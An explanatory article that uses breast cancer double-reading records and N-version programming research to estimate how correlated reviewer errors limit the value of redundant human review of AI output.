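# Does redundant human review catch AI errors when reviewers share blind spots?

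## What is double reading, and what can it show about reviewing AI output?

Double reading is a breast cancer screening procedure in which two trained readers, usually radiologists, each decide whether the same mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) looks suspicious. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, describe it as the usual arrangement outside the United States; in the United States, a single reader mostly decides alone. A second reader is used because very few of the women screened have cancer, and a cancer may appear only as a subtle mark that a competent reader will sometimes miss.

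People who plan AI oversight often want a second person to check a model's code or reports where a mistake would be serious, assuming that each reviewer will catch some of the errors the other misses. Testing this assumption requires a record of the errors that both reviewers missed, which few organisations have. Cancer screening programmes have such a record because they follow the women whom two readers have cleared and count the cancers that appear afterwards.

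### One mammogram in Norway

BreastScreen Norway, the national programme, invites about 680,000 women aged 50 to 69 for screening every two years. A radiologist looks at each woman's images and scores each breast from 1 to 5, where 1 is normal, 2 is probably benign, 3 is intermediate suspicion, 4 is probably malignant and 5 is high suspicion of malignancy. A second radiologist then scores the same images without knowing the first one's conclusion. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports a median time of 25 seconds per reading, based on about 438,000 readings from the programme's 2024 records.

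If both radiologists gave a 1 to both breasts, the readings are concordant negative, and the woman gets the all-clear and another screening invitation two years later. If either radiologist gave a score of 2 or higher, the case goes to a consensus meeting. This is Norway's form of arbitration, the step that decides whether to recall a woman for further tests. The two radiologists discuss the images and either recall her or dismiss the suspicion, and they consult a third if they cannot agree. Readings that reach the meeting are called discordant if one radiologist gave a 1 and the other a 2 or more, and concordant positive if both gave a 2 or more.

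In 2024 the programme sent 7.2% of examinations to radiologists for a consensus discussion, recalled 3.2% of the women for further tests and found cancer in 0.63%. The radiologists therefore decided against further tests for more than half of the women whose images at least one reader had flagged.

A cancer diagnosed because of a recall is a screen-detected cancer. If the further tests find no cancer, the recall was a false positive. People who are not recalled get a negative result. Some of them will notice a lump or another symptom before their next invitation, and a cancer diagnosed in that gap is an interval cancer. Others will have no symptoms, but the readers will find a tumour at the next screening, which is called a next-round cancer.

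Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, traced 487,118 Norwegian women along these paths. The women had a screening between 2006 and 2017, and the team looked for cancers over the two years that followed. (They counted a cancer after a false-positive recall as an interval cancer only if it came more than six months after the screening.)

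| Path through the first screening | Women | Screen-detected cancers | Interval cancers | Next-round cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both readers scored 1 | 437,096 | – | 735 | 1,650 |
| Consensus dismissed the suspicion | 30,242 | – | 117 | 277 |
| Consensus recalled the woman | 19,780 | 3,024 | 59 | 89 |
| All | 487,118 | 3,024 | 911 | 2,016 |

The last column covers only the 392,677 women whom the team could follow to their next screening.

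Most of the interval cancers, 735 of 911, are in the top row. Two radiologists read each of these women's images, and neither gave a score of 2 or higher. Their scores did not distinguish these 735 women from the other 436,000 in the row. The 117 in the second row are a different kind of failure, because at least one reader had raised a suspicion that was then dismissed at the meeting.

### Blinding and arbitration

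Programmes differ in how they combine the two readings. According to the review *Double reading in breast cancer screening*, the benefit of a second reader depends on this and on whether the two readers can see each other's decisions.

Double reading can be blinded or unblinded. In Norway it is blinded, so neither radiologist knows the other's answer. In an unblinded service, the second reader can see the first reader's decision before giving an opinion. Kelly and colleagues studied five British screening services, four of which used unblinded second reading and one blinded.

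Blinded reading is also called "independent double reading", a term that can mislead because "independent" describes only the procedure. The two readers' errors may still be statistically dependent, meaning that a miss by one changes the probability of a miss by the other. Blinding prevents the second reader from relying on the first reader's judgment, but two people with similar training can still overlook the same faint shadow.

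Arbitration also comes in two main styles. Three of the five British services arbitrated only the cases on which the readers disagreed, and sent women flagged by both readers straight to the assessment clinic. The other two arbitrated every case that at least one reader had flagged, as Norway does. The choice changes the workload a good deal. The first three services sent between 2.7% and 3.9% of their cases to arbitration, while the other two sent 5.6% and 12.1%.

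Arbitration filters the cases that either reader flags. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) points out that if a programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, it would necessarily recall more healthy women than a single reader would. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) lets services use either a single third reader or a small panel, and states that the arbitrator can reduce the recall rate but cannot help the programme find more cancers. An arbitrator sees only images that a reader has already flagged, and so may dismiss a cancer that one reader caught but cannot find one that both cleared.

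That limit also applies to AI oversight. If a plan calls in a third reviewer only when the first two disagree, the third reviewer never checks an error that the first two both pass.

### Measuring accuracy, and why follow-up matters

Two measures describe how well a reader, or a whole programme, does. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears:

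- sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)
- specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives)

*High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* gives rates for the Norwegian screening programme from 2017 to 2021. Per thousand screenings, the programme recalled 33 women, found 6.2 cancers and later learned of 1.8 interval cancers. If those eight were all the cancers, its sensitivity was 6.2 / 8.0, or about 78%. It recalled roughly 27 of the 992 women without cancer, so its specificity was about 97%.

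Measured sensitivity can depend heavily on the length of follow-up, because its denominator includes missed cancers, which someone has to find. Specificity barely changes, because healthy women are numerous and easy to count. Kelly and colleagues tested a mammography AI from Google on 115,973 British screenings. The AI's sensitivity was 0.913 when they counted only screen-detected cancers as true cases. It fell to 0.541 when they followed the women for 39 months, which covers the three-year British screening interval and allows for some delay.

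The AI and the images were the same, but the count of cancers had grown from 876 to 2,001 with the addition of 336 interval cancers and 789 next-round cancers. The AI had flagged only about a quarter of each added group. The longer count is even more important for evaluating human readers than for evaluating the AI. The shorter count includes only the cancers that the two readers and arbitrator found, so they would score 100% however poor they were. On the longer count, the British programme had found 876 of 2,001, or 44%.

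The long count, by contrast, can overstate the number of joint misses, meaning true cases that every reviewer passes. A tumour found two years after a clear mammogram may not have been visible on it, or may not have existed yet. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which radiologists who knew about the later diagnosis went back to the earlier images and could see 20 to 25% of interval cancers there. So the 735 Norwegian interval cancers that followed two scores of 1 include joint misses, but they should not all be counted as such. A cancer found at the next screening round has had even longer to develop since the clear mammogram.

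English services try to tell the two kinds apart. Under the guidance *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, a service that learns of an interval cancer should compare the woman's earlier mammograms with those taken at diagnosis. About three women in every thousand develop such a cancer in the three years after a normal result. Under *Breast screening reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers*, services report these cases partly to track the programme's performance and partly so that readers can learn from them.

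Kelly and colleagues found that local databases could be missing interval cancers, so they added known cases until each service matched its rate in the national system. They also ran the AI silently alongside live screening at 12 London sites for about two months, but had no long follow-up for that phase. After the first two weeks, the AI had flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader, so they made its threshold stricter. The recall rate was the best guide they had. It shows when a reader flags too many women, but two readers with the same recall rate may miss very different numbers of cancers.

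Most systems for reviewing documents, software or decisions have no equivalent of a screening appointment two years later, which can reveal an error that both reviewers missed. Managers can count how often reviewers object and how often they disagree, but when both reviewers approve faulty work, its file looks the same as the file for sound work.

### The two places AI can take

In a chain of review, AI can either check work alongside other reviewers or produce the work that people check.

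Kelly and colleagues list three ways to use AI as a checker in mammography: it can assist a human reader, read independently in place of one of the two humans, or sort cases beforehand into those that need one human reader and those that need two. *AIMS Norway*, a large trial run by the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, is now testing the sorting approach. In the first part, one radiologist reads the examinations that the AI rates as low risk and two read the rest, and none of them can see the AI's result at the first reading. In the second part, which the institute planned to start in 2026, the radiologists see the result from the outset. The two parts thus differ in the same way as blinded and unblinded double reading, except that the result hidden or shown is the AI's rather than another radiologist's. Radiologists who see the AI's answer first may be prone to automation bias, the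 tendency to accept a machine's answer, or its failure to flag anything, when their own judgement would have been better.

The value of an AI checker depends on which cancers it catches. Hovda and colleagues calculated that giving one of the two readings to an AI would halve Norway's reading time, from 6.5 to 3.3 full-time years of work. That is a modest saving for a country whose breast centres have about 70 radiologist positions, and they suggest that the main benefit may be higher sensitivity. An AI that missed every cancer the remaining radiologist missed would not bring that benefit, however accurate it was by itself.

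AI can also come at the start of the chain, where the model writes the summary, the code or the plan of action, and people judge it. A mammogram is not AI output, so applying double reading to this case means treating the model's output as the image, a real error in it as the cancer, and a reviewer's objection as the recall. Evidence from work on text, code and agents would have to show how far the comparison holds in those fields.

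With the model as producer, an error escapes only if the model makes it and every later reviewer passes it. For two reviewers the probability is a product of three terms:

P(error escapes) = P(model errs) × P(first reviewer passes it, given the error) × P(second reviewer passes it, given the error and the first reviewer's pass)

The middle term is the first reviewer's miss rate on the errors this particular model makes, which may be harder to spot than the errors used to measure that reviewer's accuracy. Redundancy depends on the last term, the second reviewer's miss rate on errors the first reviewer missed. Plans for layered review usually substitute the second reviewer's ordinary miss rate, which ignores the possibility that errors the first reviewer missed are harder than average to see.

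Suppose a model produces 100 faulty outputs, and each of two reviewers, working alone, would catch 80 of them. The first reviewer misses 20. If the second catches 80% of those, four errors escape. But if the 20 are mostly difficult ones, the second reviewer might catch only ten of them, along with 70 of the 80 the first caught, and ten errors escape. Each reviewer catches 80% of the errors in both cases, so testing either reviewer alone could not distinguish the cases. The question for the screening record is therefore whether adding a reviewer removes as many of the remaining errors as that reviewer's own accuracy would predict, or fewer.

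## How much is a second reviewer worth when errors coincide?

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, together they miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if their misses are independent and 20% if they miss the same errors.

The error correlation φ (phi) places a pair between these extremes. To calculate it, take a set of known errors, give each reviewer a 1 for every miss and a 0 for every catch, and correlate the two columns. For two reviewers with the same miss rate p,

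P(both miss) = p² + φp(1 − p)

The term p² is the joint miss rate under independence, and the rest is the excess due to correlation. Dividing by p gives the second reviewer's miss rate on the errors that the first has missed, which is p + φ(1 − p). With p = 20%:

| φ | Both miss | Second reviewer's miss rate on the first one's misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
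| 1 | 20% | 100% |

If the miss rates differ, p² becomes p₁p₂ and p(1 − p) becomes √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

A small φ can still matter when misses are rare. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives a hypothetical audit of 1,000 medical cases in which a clinician is wrong on 9.5%, a language model on 7.5%, and both on 1.5%. Independent errors would coincide on 0.71% of cases, so shared errors are 2.1 times as common as independence predicts, even though φ is only about 0.10. For two reviewers who each miss 1% of errors, a φ of 0.25 would make joint misses 26 times as common as if their misses were independent.

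### Why average accuracy is the wrong number

The formula for escaped AI errors requires the first reviewer's miss rate on this model's errors and the second reviewer's miss rate on the errors the first missed. Miss rates measured on typical errors can be very different from both.

Suppose 80 of every 100 errors are easy and 20 are hard, and any reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. One reviewer working alone misses 8 easy errors and 12 hard ones, or 20% of the total. The errors left for the second reviewer are therefore 60% hard. With the same miss rates and working separately, the second reviewer misses 0.8 of the easy ones and 7.2 of the hard ones. Eight errors escape both reviewers, compared with four if the second reviewer missed only 20% of the remaining errors. This corresponds to a correlation (φ) of 0.25 between the reviewers' misses.

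The first reviewer's miss rate also depends on the model. Suppose the model makes 50 errors per 1,000 outputs in this mix, 40 easy and 10 hard, and four get past both reviewers. Its developers then cut the easy errors to 2.5 but leave all 10 hard ones. The model now makes a quarter as many errors, but 3.6 still get past both reviewers. Multiplying the new error rate by the old joint miss rate of 8% would give an estimate of only one.

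In the new mix of errors, each reviewer misses 50% and the pair misses 29%, while φ falls from 0.25 to 0.16. So φ depends on the errors as well as the reviewers, and a lower φ does not always mean fewer joint misses.

### Varying difficulty is enough to correlate errors

The general result behind this example comes from software engineering. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the programs vote. This hope depended on the programs failing independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that separate development could not guarantee this.

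Put in terms of review, let θ(i) be the probability that a reviewer drawn at random from some population misses error i. Two reviewers who work separately both miss that particular error with probability θ(i)². Averaging over all errors gives E[θ²], where E stands for the average. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]², so

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ]² is the rate that independence would give. Variance cannot be negative, so under these assumptions the pair never does better than independence on average, and matches it only if every error is equally hard. The φ in the earlier formula equals Var(θ) / (p(1 − p)), where p = E[θ]. In the example with easy and hard errors, the variance is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04, which accounts for the extra four percentage points.

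A second reviewer can be more likely to miss an error that the first missed even if the two never talk, copy each other or share a teacher, because the first reviewer's miss is evidence that the error is hard to catch. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%.

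Assuming independence underestimates joint failures more when failures are concentrated in a few cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a constructed example in which a typical program fails on 0.58% of inputs, all of them among the 1% that are difficult. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0034% of inputs. In the example, both fail on 0.37%, over a hundred times as many, and the second program fails on 64% of the inputs on which the first fails.

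Blinding therefore cannot make errors independent. However, the result is an average over possible pairs of reviewers, and a particular pair may do better or worse. Estimating θ for a single case requires showing that case to many reviewers.

### Reviewers who find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both reviewers come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two come from different ones, so that each has its own difficulty function:

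P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative when the errors that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. Suppose half of a model's errors are wrong figures and half are faulty arguments. An accountant misses 5% of the wrong figures and 35% of the faulty arguments, while a lawyer misses 35% of the wrong figures and 5% of the faulty arguments. Each misses 20% overall. Together they miss 0.05 × 0.35 = 1.75% of each type, compared with 4% for two independent reviewers and 6.25% for two such accountants.

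Littlewood and colleagues thought that nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, and knew of it only in data from a rather contrived experiment. But they expected different methods to have somewhat different difficulty functions. In that case, two equally reliable methods have fewer joint failures on average than one method used twice, even if the covariance is positive. Equal reliability matters because a much weaker partner, even a very different one, can leave more joint failures than using the stronger method twice.

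### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. The researchers gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification, and each student separately wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

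Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, and eight failed together on two of those cases. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 cases with multiple failures.

About half the faults occurred in more than one program, including programs from different universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one student overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The students gave similar answers when asked which parts of the task had been hardest.

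One explanation that Knight and Leveson considered is that compilers and tests may catch mostly one-off slips and leave behind the mistakes that many people make. If so, AI output that has passed automated checks would contain an unusually high share of errors that human reviewers also tend to miss.

Redundancy still helped. Littlewood and colleagues report that three of the student programs voting together were on average ten times as reliable as a single program, although some trios were less reliable than some single programs.

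Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers and found the same pattern. Among 48 accepted programs, joint failures occurred on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Having the programs vote in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. Ron and colleagues traced most of the faults to weak points in the specification, which was the one Knight and Leveson had given their students. Knight and Leveson had thought that none of the students' common faults came from ambiguity in it. If Ron and colleagues are right, reviewers who follow the same written guideline may also make the same errors where it has gaps.

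In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested voting among AI-written programs on a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the reliability gain expected if the programs failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all the programs.

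### A radiologist with a detection tool

The programs in these experiments had no access to each other's answers. A person who works with a machine usually sees its output, and the model has to allow for that. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) worked this out for a radiologist whose software marks suspicious features on a mammogram.

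They began by treating radiologist and tool as two separate searchers, so that a feature goes unexamined only if both overlook it. The probability of that is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance, as in Littlewood and Miller's formula. They judged this version unrealistic, because radiologists may not separate noticing a feature from judging it, and the marks may change how they read the image. Their alternative allows for any such influence. For women who have cancer, and with the bar meaning "given that",

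P(reader misses) = P(tool catches) × P(reader misses | tool catches) + P(tool misses) × P(reader misses | tool misses)

They applied the formula separately to easy and difficult cancers, using invented but realistic numbers:

| Cancers | Share in practice | Tool misses | Reader misses if tool catches | Reader misses if tool misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

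Overall, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers. If engineers cut the tool's misses tenfold on easy cancers, which are nine times as common as difficult ones, the reader's overall miss rate would fall only to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1%. The second improvement helps more because the reader is 50 percentage points more likely to miss a difficult cancer when the tool misses it, compared with 4 points for an easy one. Even with a perfect tool, the reader would miss 16.6% of cancers, because the reader sometimes dismisses a cancer that the tool has marked.

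A trial's mix of cases can make its results misleading. With the same numbers, if difficult cancers make up 20% of the trial cases instead of 10%, the reader misses 23.5% of cancers, with no change in anyone's skill. The 50-point gap could also appear even if the reader ignored the tool. Strigini and colleagues point out that the "difficult" group might contain some cancers that reader and tool both tend to miss and others that both tend to detect.

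### Adding more reviewers

A common summary for larger panels is the effective number of reviewers. If n reviewers have an average pairwise correlation φ,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

The effective number of reviewers is the number of independent reviewers whose average error rate would vary as much from sample to sample as the actual panel's. With φ = 0.25, two reviewers count as 1.6, five as 2.5 and ten as 3.1. The effective number cannot exceed 1/φ, which is 4 here, however many reviewers join.

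Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the measure to nine language models that judged relations between sentences, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Their average φ was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges, and a larger panel with the same average φ could not have exceeded 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

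Items that divided human annotators explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's accuracy shortfall on this dataset, so the models seem to have had their own shared blind spots. Kohli put the effective number for human panels at 4.0 to 5.8. That estimate is rougher because it draws ten labels per item from a pool and treats the annotators as interchangeable.

The effective number measures how much independent evidence a panel supplies, not how accurate the panel is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied three leading models from different companies as judges of which of two answers is better. The three had a φ of 0.56 and made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Their effective number was only 1.4, yet their majority was right on 93.3% of pairs. A mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models had a higher effective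 number, 3.8, but was right on 91.5%.

Nor does the effective number determine how many errors every reviewer misses. Consider two situations in which each reviewer misses 20% of errors and φ is 0.25. One is the earlier mix of easy and hard errors. In the other, no reviewer can see 5.9% of the errors, and each misses 15% of the rest. The share of errors that all reviewers miss is then:

| Reviewers | Independent | Easy and hard errors | Some errors invisible to all |
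|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 4.4% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 5.9% |

The two situations look identical with two reviewers, but with ten, one has almost no joint misses and the other still has 5.9%. This floor is the share of errors that nobody in the available population would catch, so adding reviewers from the same population cannot lower it. Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how failures coincide.

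### Which rule turns opinions into a decision?

So far, an error has counted as caught if any reviewer flags it. Requiring more reviewers to agree reduces false alarms but misses more errors. To compare these rules, we use the same mix of easy and hard errors as before and suppose that reviewers never flag 80% of sound outputs, while each reviewer has a 25% chance of flagging each of the other 20%. A single reviewer then misses 20% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs. The figures in brackets show the results for the same reviewers if their errors were independent.

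| Rule | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 5% |
| Either of two flags | 8% (4%) | 8.8% (9.8%) |
| Both of two must flag | 32% (36%) | 1.3% (0.3%) |
| Any of three flags | 4.4% (0.8%) | 11.6% (14.3%) |
| At least two of three flag | 15.2% (10.4%) | 3.1% (0.7%) |

In 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, adding a second reviewer and accepting a flag from either one catches six more errors and adds about 36 false alarms. Requiring both reviewers to flag an output misses more errors than using a single reviewer, so it suits only work where false alarms are the main problem. Sending flagged cases to an arbitrator gives results between those of these two rules, and misses at least the 8% of errors that neither reviewer flagged.

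The effect of correlation depends on the rule. Under "either flags", correlation doubles the misses but slightly reduces the false alarms, because the two reviewers more often suspect the same sound output. Under "both must flag", it slightly reduces the misses but multiplies the false alarms.

A majority vote reduces both kinds of mistake in this example, but enlarging the panel soon stops helping. Each reviewer misses a hard error 60% of the time, so the majority of a larger panel is more likely to miss it. The overall miss rate falls to 14.3% with five reviewers, then rises back towards 20% as more are added. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in software and gave a case in which seven programs were better than any larger number.

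Diversity can also make review worse under a majority rule. Suppose three rare types of error each make up 10% of all errors, and each of three reviewers always misses a different two of these types but catches everything else. Each reviewer alone misses 20% of errors. But two of the three reviewers miss each rare type, so the majority misses 30%. The group would catch every error if a single flag were enough.

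## How often do two radiologists miss the same cancer, and why?

In Norway, a radiologist flags about 71% of the cancers found at screening or in the following two years, but only about 36% of those that the other radiologist missed. Most of this gap comes from tumours that nobody could have seen on the image. Among cancers that were probably visible, a radiologist flags about 83% overall and 71% of those that the other missed. A second reader therefore helps less than if the two radiologists' errors were independent, but considerably more than the figures for all cancers suggest. These percentages are estimates, and some of the inputs are uncertain.

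### What the second reader finds

*Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009) covers 1,033,870 Norwegian screenings, mostly on film, that detected 5,611 cancers. In 1,326 of these cases (23.6%), one of the two radiologists had scored the images as normal. The share was almost the same in the later digital screenings that Martiniussen and colleagues studied, at 697 of 3,024 cancers (23.0%).

The second reader accounts for roughly 349 of the 697 cancers, because a lone reader would have been the one who flagged the cancer about half the time. The table makes the same adjustment for the earlier Norwegian figures, but the English and Dutch records show directly which cancers only the second reader flagged.

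| Programme | Screenings | Cancers found | Added by the second reader | Gain over one reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, mostly film | 1,033,870 | 5,611 | about 663 | 13% |
| Norway, digital | 487,118 | 3,024 | about 349 | 13% |
| England | 805,206 | 7,055 | 627 | 10% |
| Southern Netherlands | 99,013 | 698 | 82 | 13% |

The English figures come from *Double reading in breast cancer screening*, which used a year of records from 33 centres. In the Dutch region, 13 radiologists working in blinded pairs read every mammogram between July 2013 and January 2015.

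Whether a second reader increases recalls depends on arbitration. The Dutch region had none, so a woman was recalled if either reader flagged her. The second reader added 612 recalls, of which 82 led to a cancer diagnosis and 530 were false positives, or about 6.5 false positives for each extra cancer. In England, the first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of women, and the two readers together flagged 6.19%. Arbitration then cut the recall rate to 4.08%. Compared with a single reader, the English programme found 627 more cancers and recalled about 5,400 fewer women, but it required a second reading for everyone and a third opinion when the readers disagreed.

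Cancers that only one reader flags tend to be smaller and less advanced. In Norway their median diameter was 11 mm, compared with 14 mm for those both readers flagged, and 16% had spread to the lymph nodes, compared with 24%. The English study found a similar pattern. Finding a tumour early may save a life, but Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, point out that small, low-grade cancers are also associated with overdiagnosis, which means detecting tumours that would never have harmed the patient. A 13% increase in cancers found may therefore overstate the health benefit.

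### Counting the cancers that both readers passed

The figures so far leave out every cancer that neither reader flagged. Adding the interval cancers gives a fuller count, though one split has to be estimated. Martiniussen and colleagues report 176 interval cancers in women whom at least one reader had flagged, but not how many of these women had one flag or two. The odds of an interval cancer were 2.1 times as high in each group as in women with two clear readings. Dividing the 176 in proportion to group size gives about 126 with one flag and 50 with two.

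| Readers who flagged the woman | Screen-detected cancers | Interval cancers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2,327 | about 50 | about 2,377 |
| One | 697 | about 126 | about 823 |
| Neither | – | 735 | 735 |
| All | 3,024 | 911 | 3,935 |

Both readers missed the 735 cancers in the third row, and one of the two missed each of the 823 in the second, so the average reader missed 29% of the 3,935 cancers. If the two readers' misses were independent, both would have missed 0.29² of the cancers, or about 334. The actual 735 corresponds to an error correlation (φ) of 0.49.

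That number was calculated by counting every interval cancer as a miss, but in the reviews that Martiniussen and colleagues cite, only 20 to 25% were visible in hindsight. If 22.5% of the 735 were visible, about 165 count as joint misses, and the other 570 are excluded from the calculation.

| | All cancers | Visible cancers only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cancers | 3,935 | 3,365 |
| One reader's miss rate | 29% | 17% |
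| Second reader's miss rate on the first one's misses | 64% | 29% |
| Joint misses expected under independence | 334 | 99 |
| Joint misses counted | 735 | 165 |
| φ | 0.49 | 0.14 |

Most of the correlation in the first column therefore comes from the 570 cancers, not from how radiologists search or interpret images. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, each of these cancers has a miss probability (θ) of 1 for every reader of that image, and mixing them with cancers that most readers catch makes the variance in difficulty large.

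The tumours' grades fit this explanation. Of the interval cancers that followed two clear readings, 41% were grade 3, the most aggressive grade, compared with 22% of the screen-detected cancers. Fast-growing tumours are the most likely to appear between two screenings without having been visible at the first.

Extra readers cannot find a tumour that left no trace on the image, although a different kind of scan or an earlier next appointment might. Similarly, two people who check an AI-written summary without the source document cannot tell that a plausible figure is wrong. They need the document, and a third reviewer without it would not help.

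### How firm is the estimate?

If 20 to 25% of the cancers were visible, φ is between 0.12 and 0.16. The 20 to 25% estimate describes interval cancers in general, including some that a reader had flagged, so the visible share may be lower among the 735 that nobody flagged. Hindsight also makes a faint mark look more suspicious than it did at the time. However, independent misses would produce only about 71 visible joint misses, or 10% of the 735, so if more than 10% were visible, the radiologists' misses coincided more often than chance would produce.

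Other assumptions make the estimate too low. It leaves out the 1,650 cancers found at the next screening after two clear readings. If a tenth of these had been visible the first time, and nothing else changed, φ would be about 0.30. The estimate also counts an interval cancer as caught if a reader flagged the woman for any reason. Martiniussen and colleagues cite an earlier Norwegian review in which the recall had been for the same finding in only 43% of the interval cancers that followed a false-positive recall. Excluding all 176 flagged interval cancers raises φ to 0.19.

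The calculation pools 196 radiologists and assumes that both readers in a pair have equal miss rates, so it describes an average pair rather than any particular two colleagues. A φ between 0.1 and 0.3 is a fairer summary than 0.14.

Cooper and colleagues report English data that allow a partial check. Among 382,490 women whose second reading was blinded, the programme found 3,355 cancers. The first readers flagged 3,066 of these and the second readers flagged 3,226. Since at least one reader must have flagged each cancer, both flagged 2,937, only the first flagged 129, and only the second flagged 289.

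The first readers thus caught 91% of the cancers that the second readers caught. If they had also caught 91% of the cancers that the second readers missed, the 129 cancers that only they caught would imply that about 13 escaped both. The real number is almost certainly higher. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,046 interval cancers over three years among 1,069,566 women from the same English trial, a rate that would produce about 730 in a group of 382,490. If just 2% of those had been visible at screening and missed by both readers, the total would exceed 13. The comparison leaves out cancers that one reader flagged and arbitration dismissed. Including them would raise the estimate of 13 somewhat, but not enough to close such a gap.

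So the records from both countries suggest that radiologists' misses are correlated. The size of the correlation is uncertain because it depends on how many of the missed cancers a careful reader could have seen.

### Why do people miss something that is in plain view?

Radiologists distinguish three ways of missing a visible tumour. In a search error, the reader's eyes never land near it. In a recognition error, the reader's eyes rest on it for a fraction of a second and move on. In a decision error, the reader looks at it longer and judges it harmless. A second reader helps with all three if the first reader's miss was partly due to chance.

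*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) measured how many misses are due to chance. Volunteers looked for a letter T among many Ls and, without being told, saw each display twice. A person who missed a T because of something about the display would miss it again, whereas chance misses would be independent of each other.

The results were much closer to chance. In one version with 18 letters, people missed 41% of the targets the first time, 36% the second time and 20% both times. Chance alone would give 15%, so the correlation between misses (φ) was about 0.22. The researchers attributed 70% to 89% of the misses to chance across four conditions. Packing the letters into tight clusters raised the miss rate from 22% to 31%, but the extra misses were mostly random too.

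One explanation is that people move their eyes before they have processed everything near the point they are looking at. Wolfe and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which mammogram readers whose gaze rested right next to a lesion looked at it next only about half the time. Readers usually return to the area and find the lesion, but sometimes they do not, and there is little reason to expect a second reader's eyes to take the same path. Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, cite other work in which expert readers often searched mammograms in different ways.

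The letter experiment compared two attempts by the same person. Two different people face the same difficult displays but have different habits, so their misses should overlap less than those from one person's two attempts. The researchers saw no sign that most people were missing the same displays, although they thought their experiment was too small to settle this.

### Hard-to-see targets

Chance plays a smaller part in misses when the target is faint. Wolfe and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that placed the letters on a mottled background, roughly like the texture of a breast X-ray. Repeated misses became more common, mainly for the low-contrast letters.

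People might miss a target twice because it is faint or because the scene around it is confusing. To separate these explanations, Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, put two Ts in some displays. When both Ts had high contrast, people missed a T on both showings of 4.8% of the displays, about as expected by chance. When one T was faint, they did so on 17.8%. If the scene were to blame, people might have missed one T the first time and the other the second time, but this happened about as often as expected by chance (4.9% against 4%). They missed the same T twice almost twice as often as expected (12.8% against 6.8%), especially when it was the faint one.

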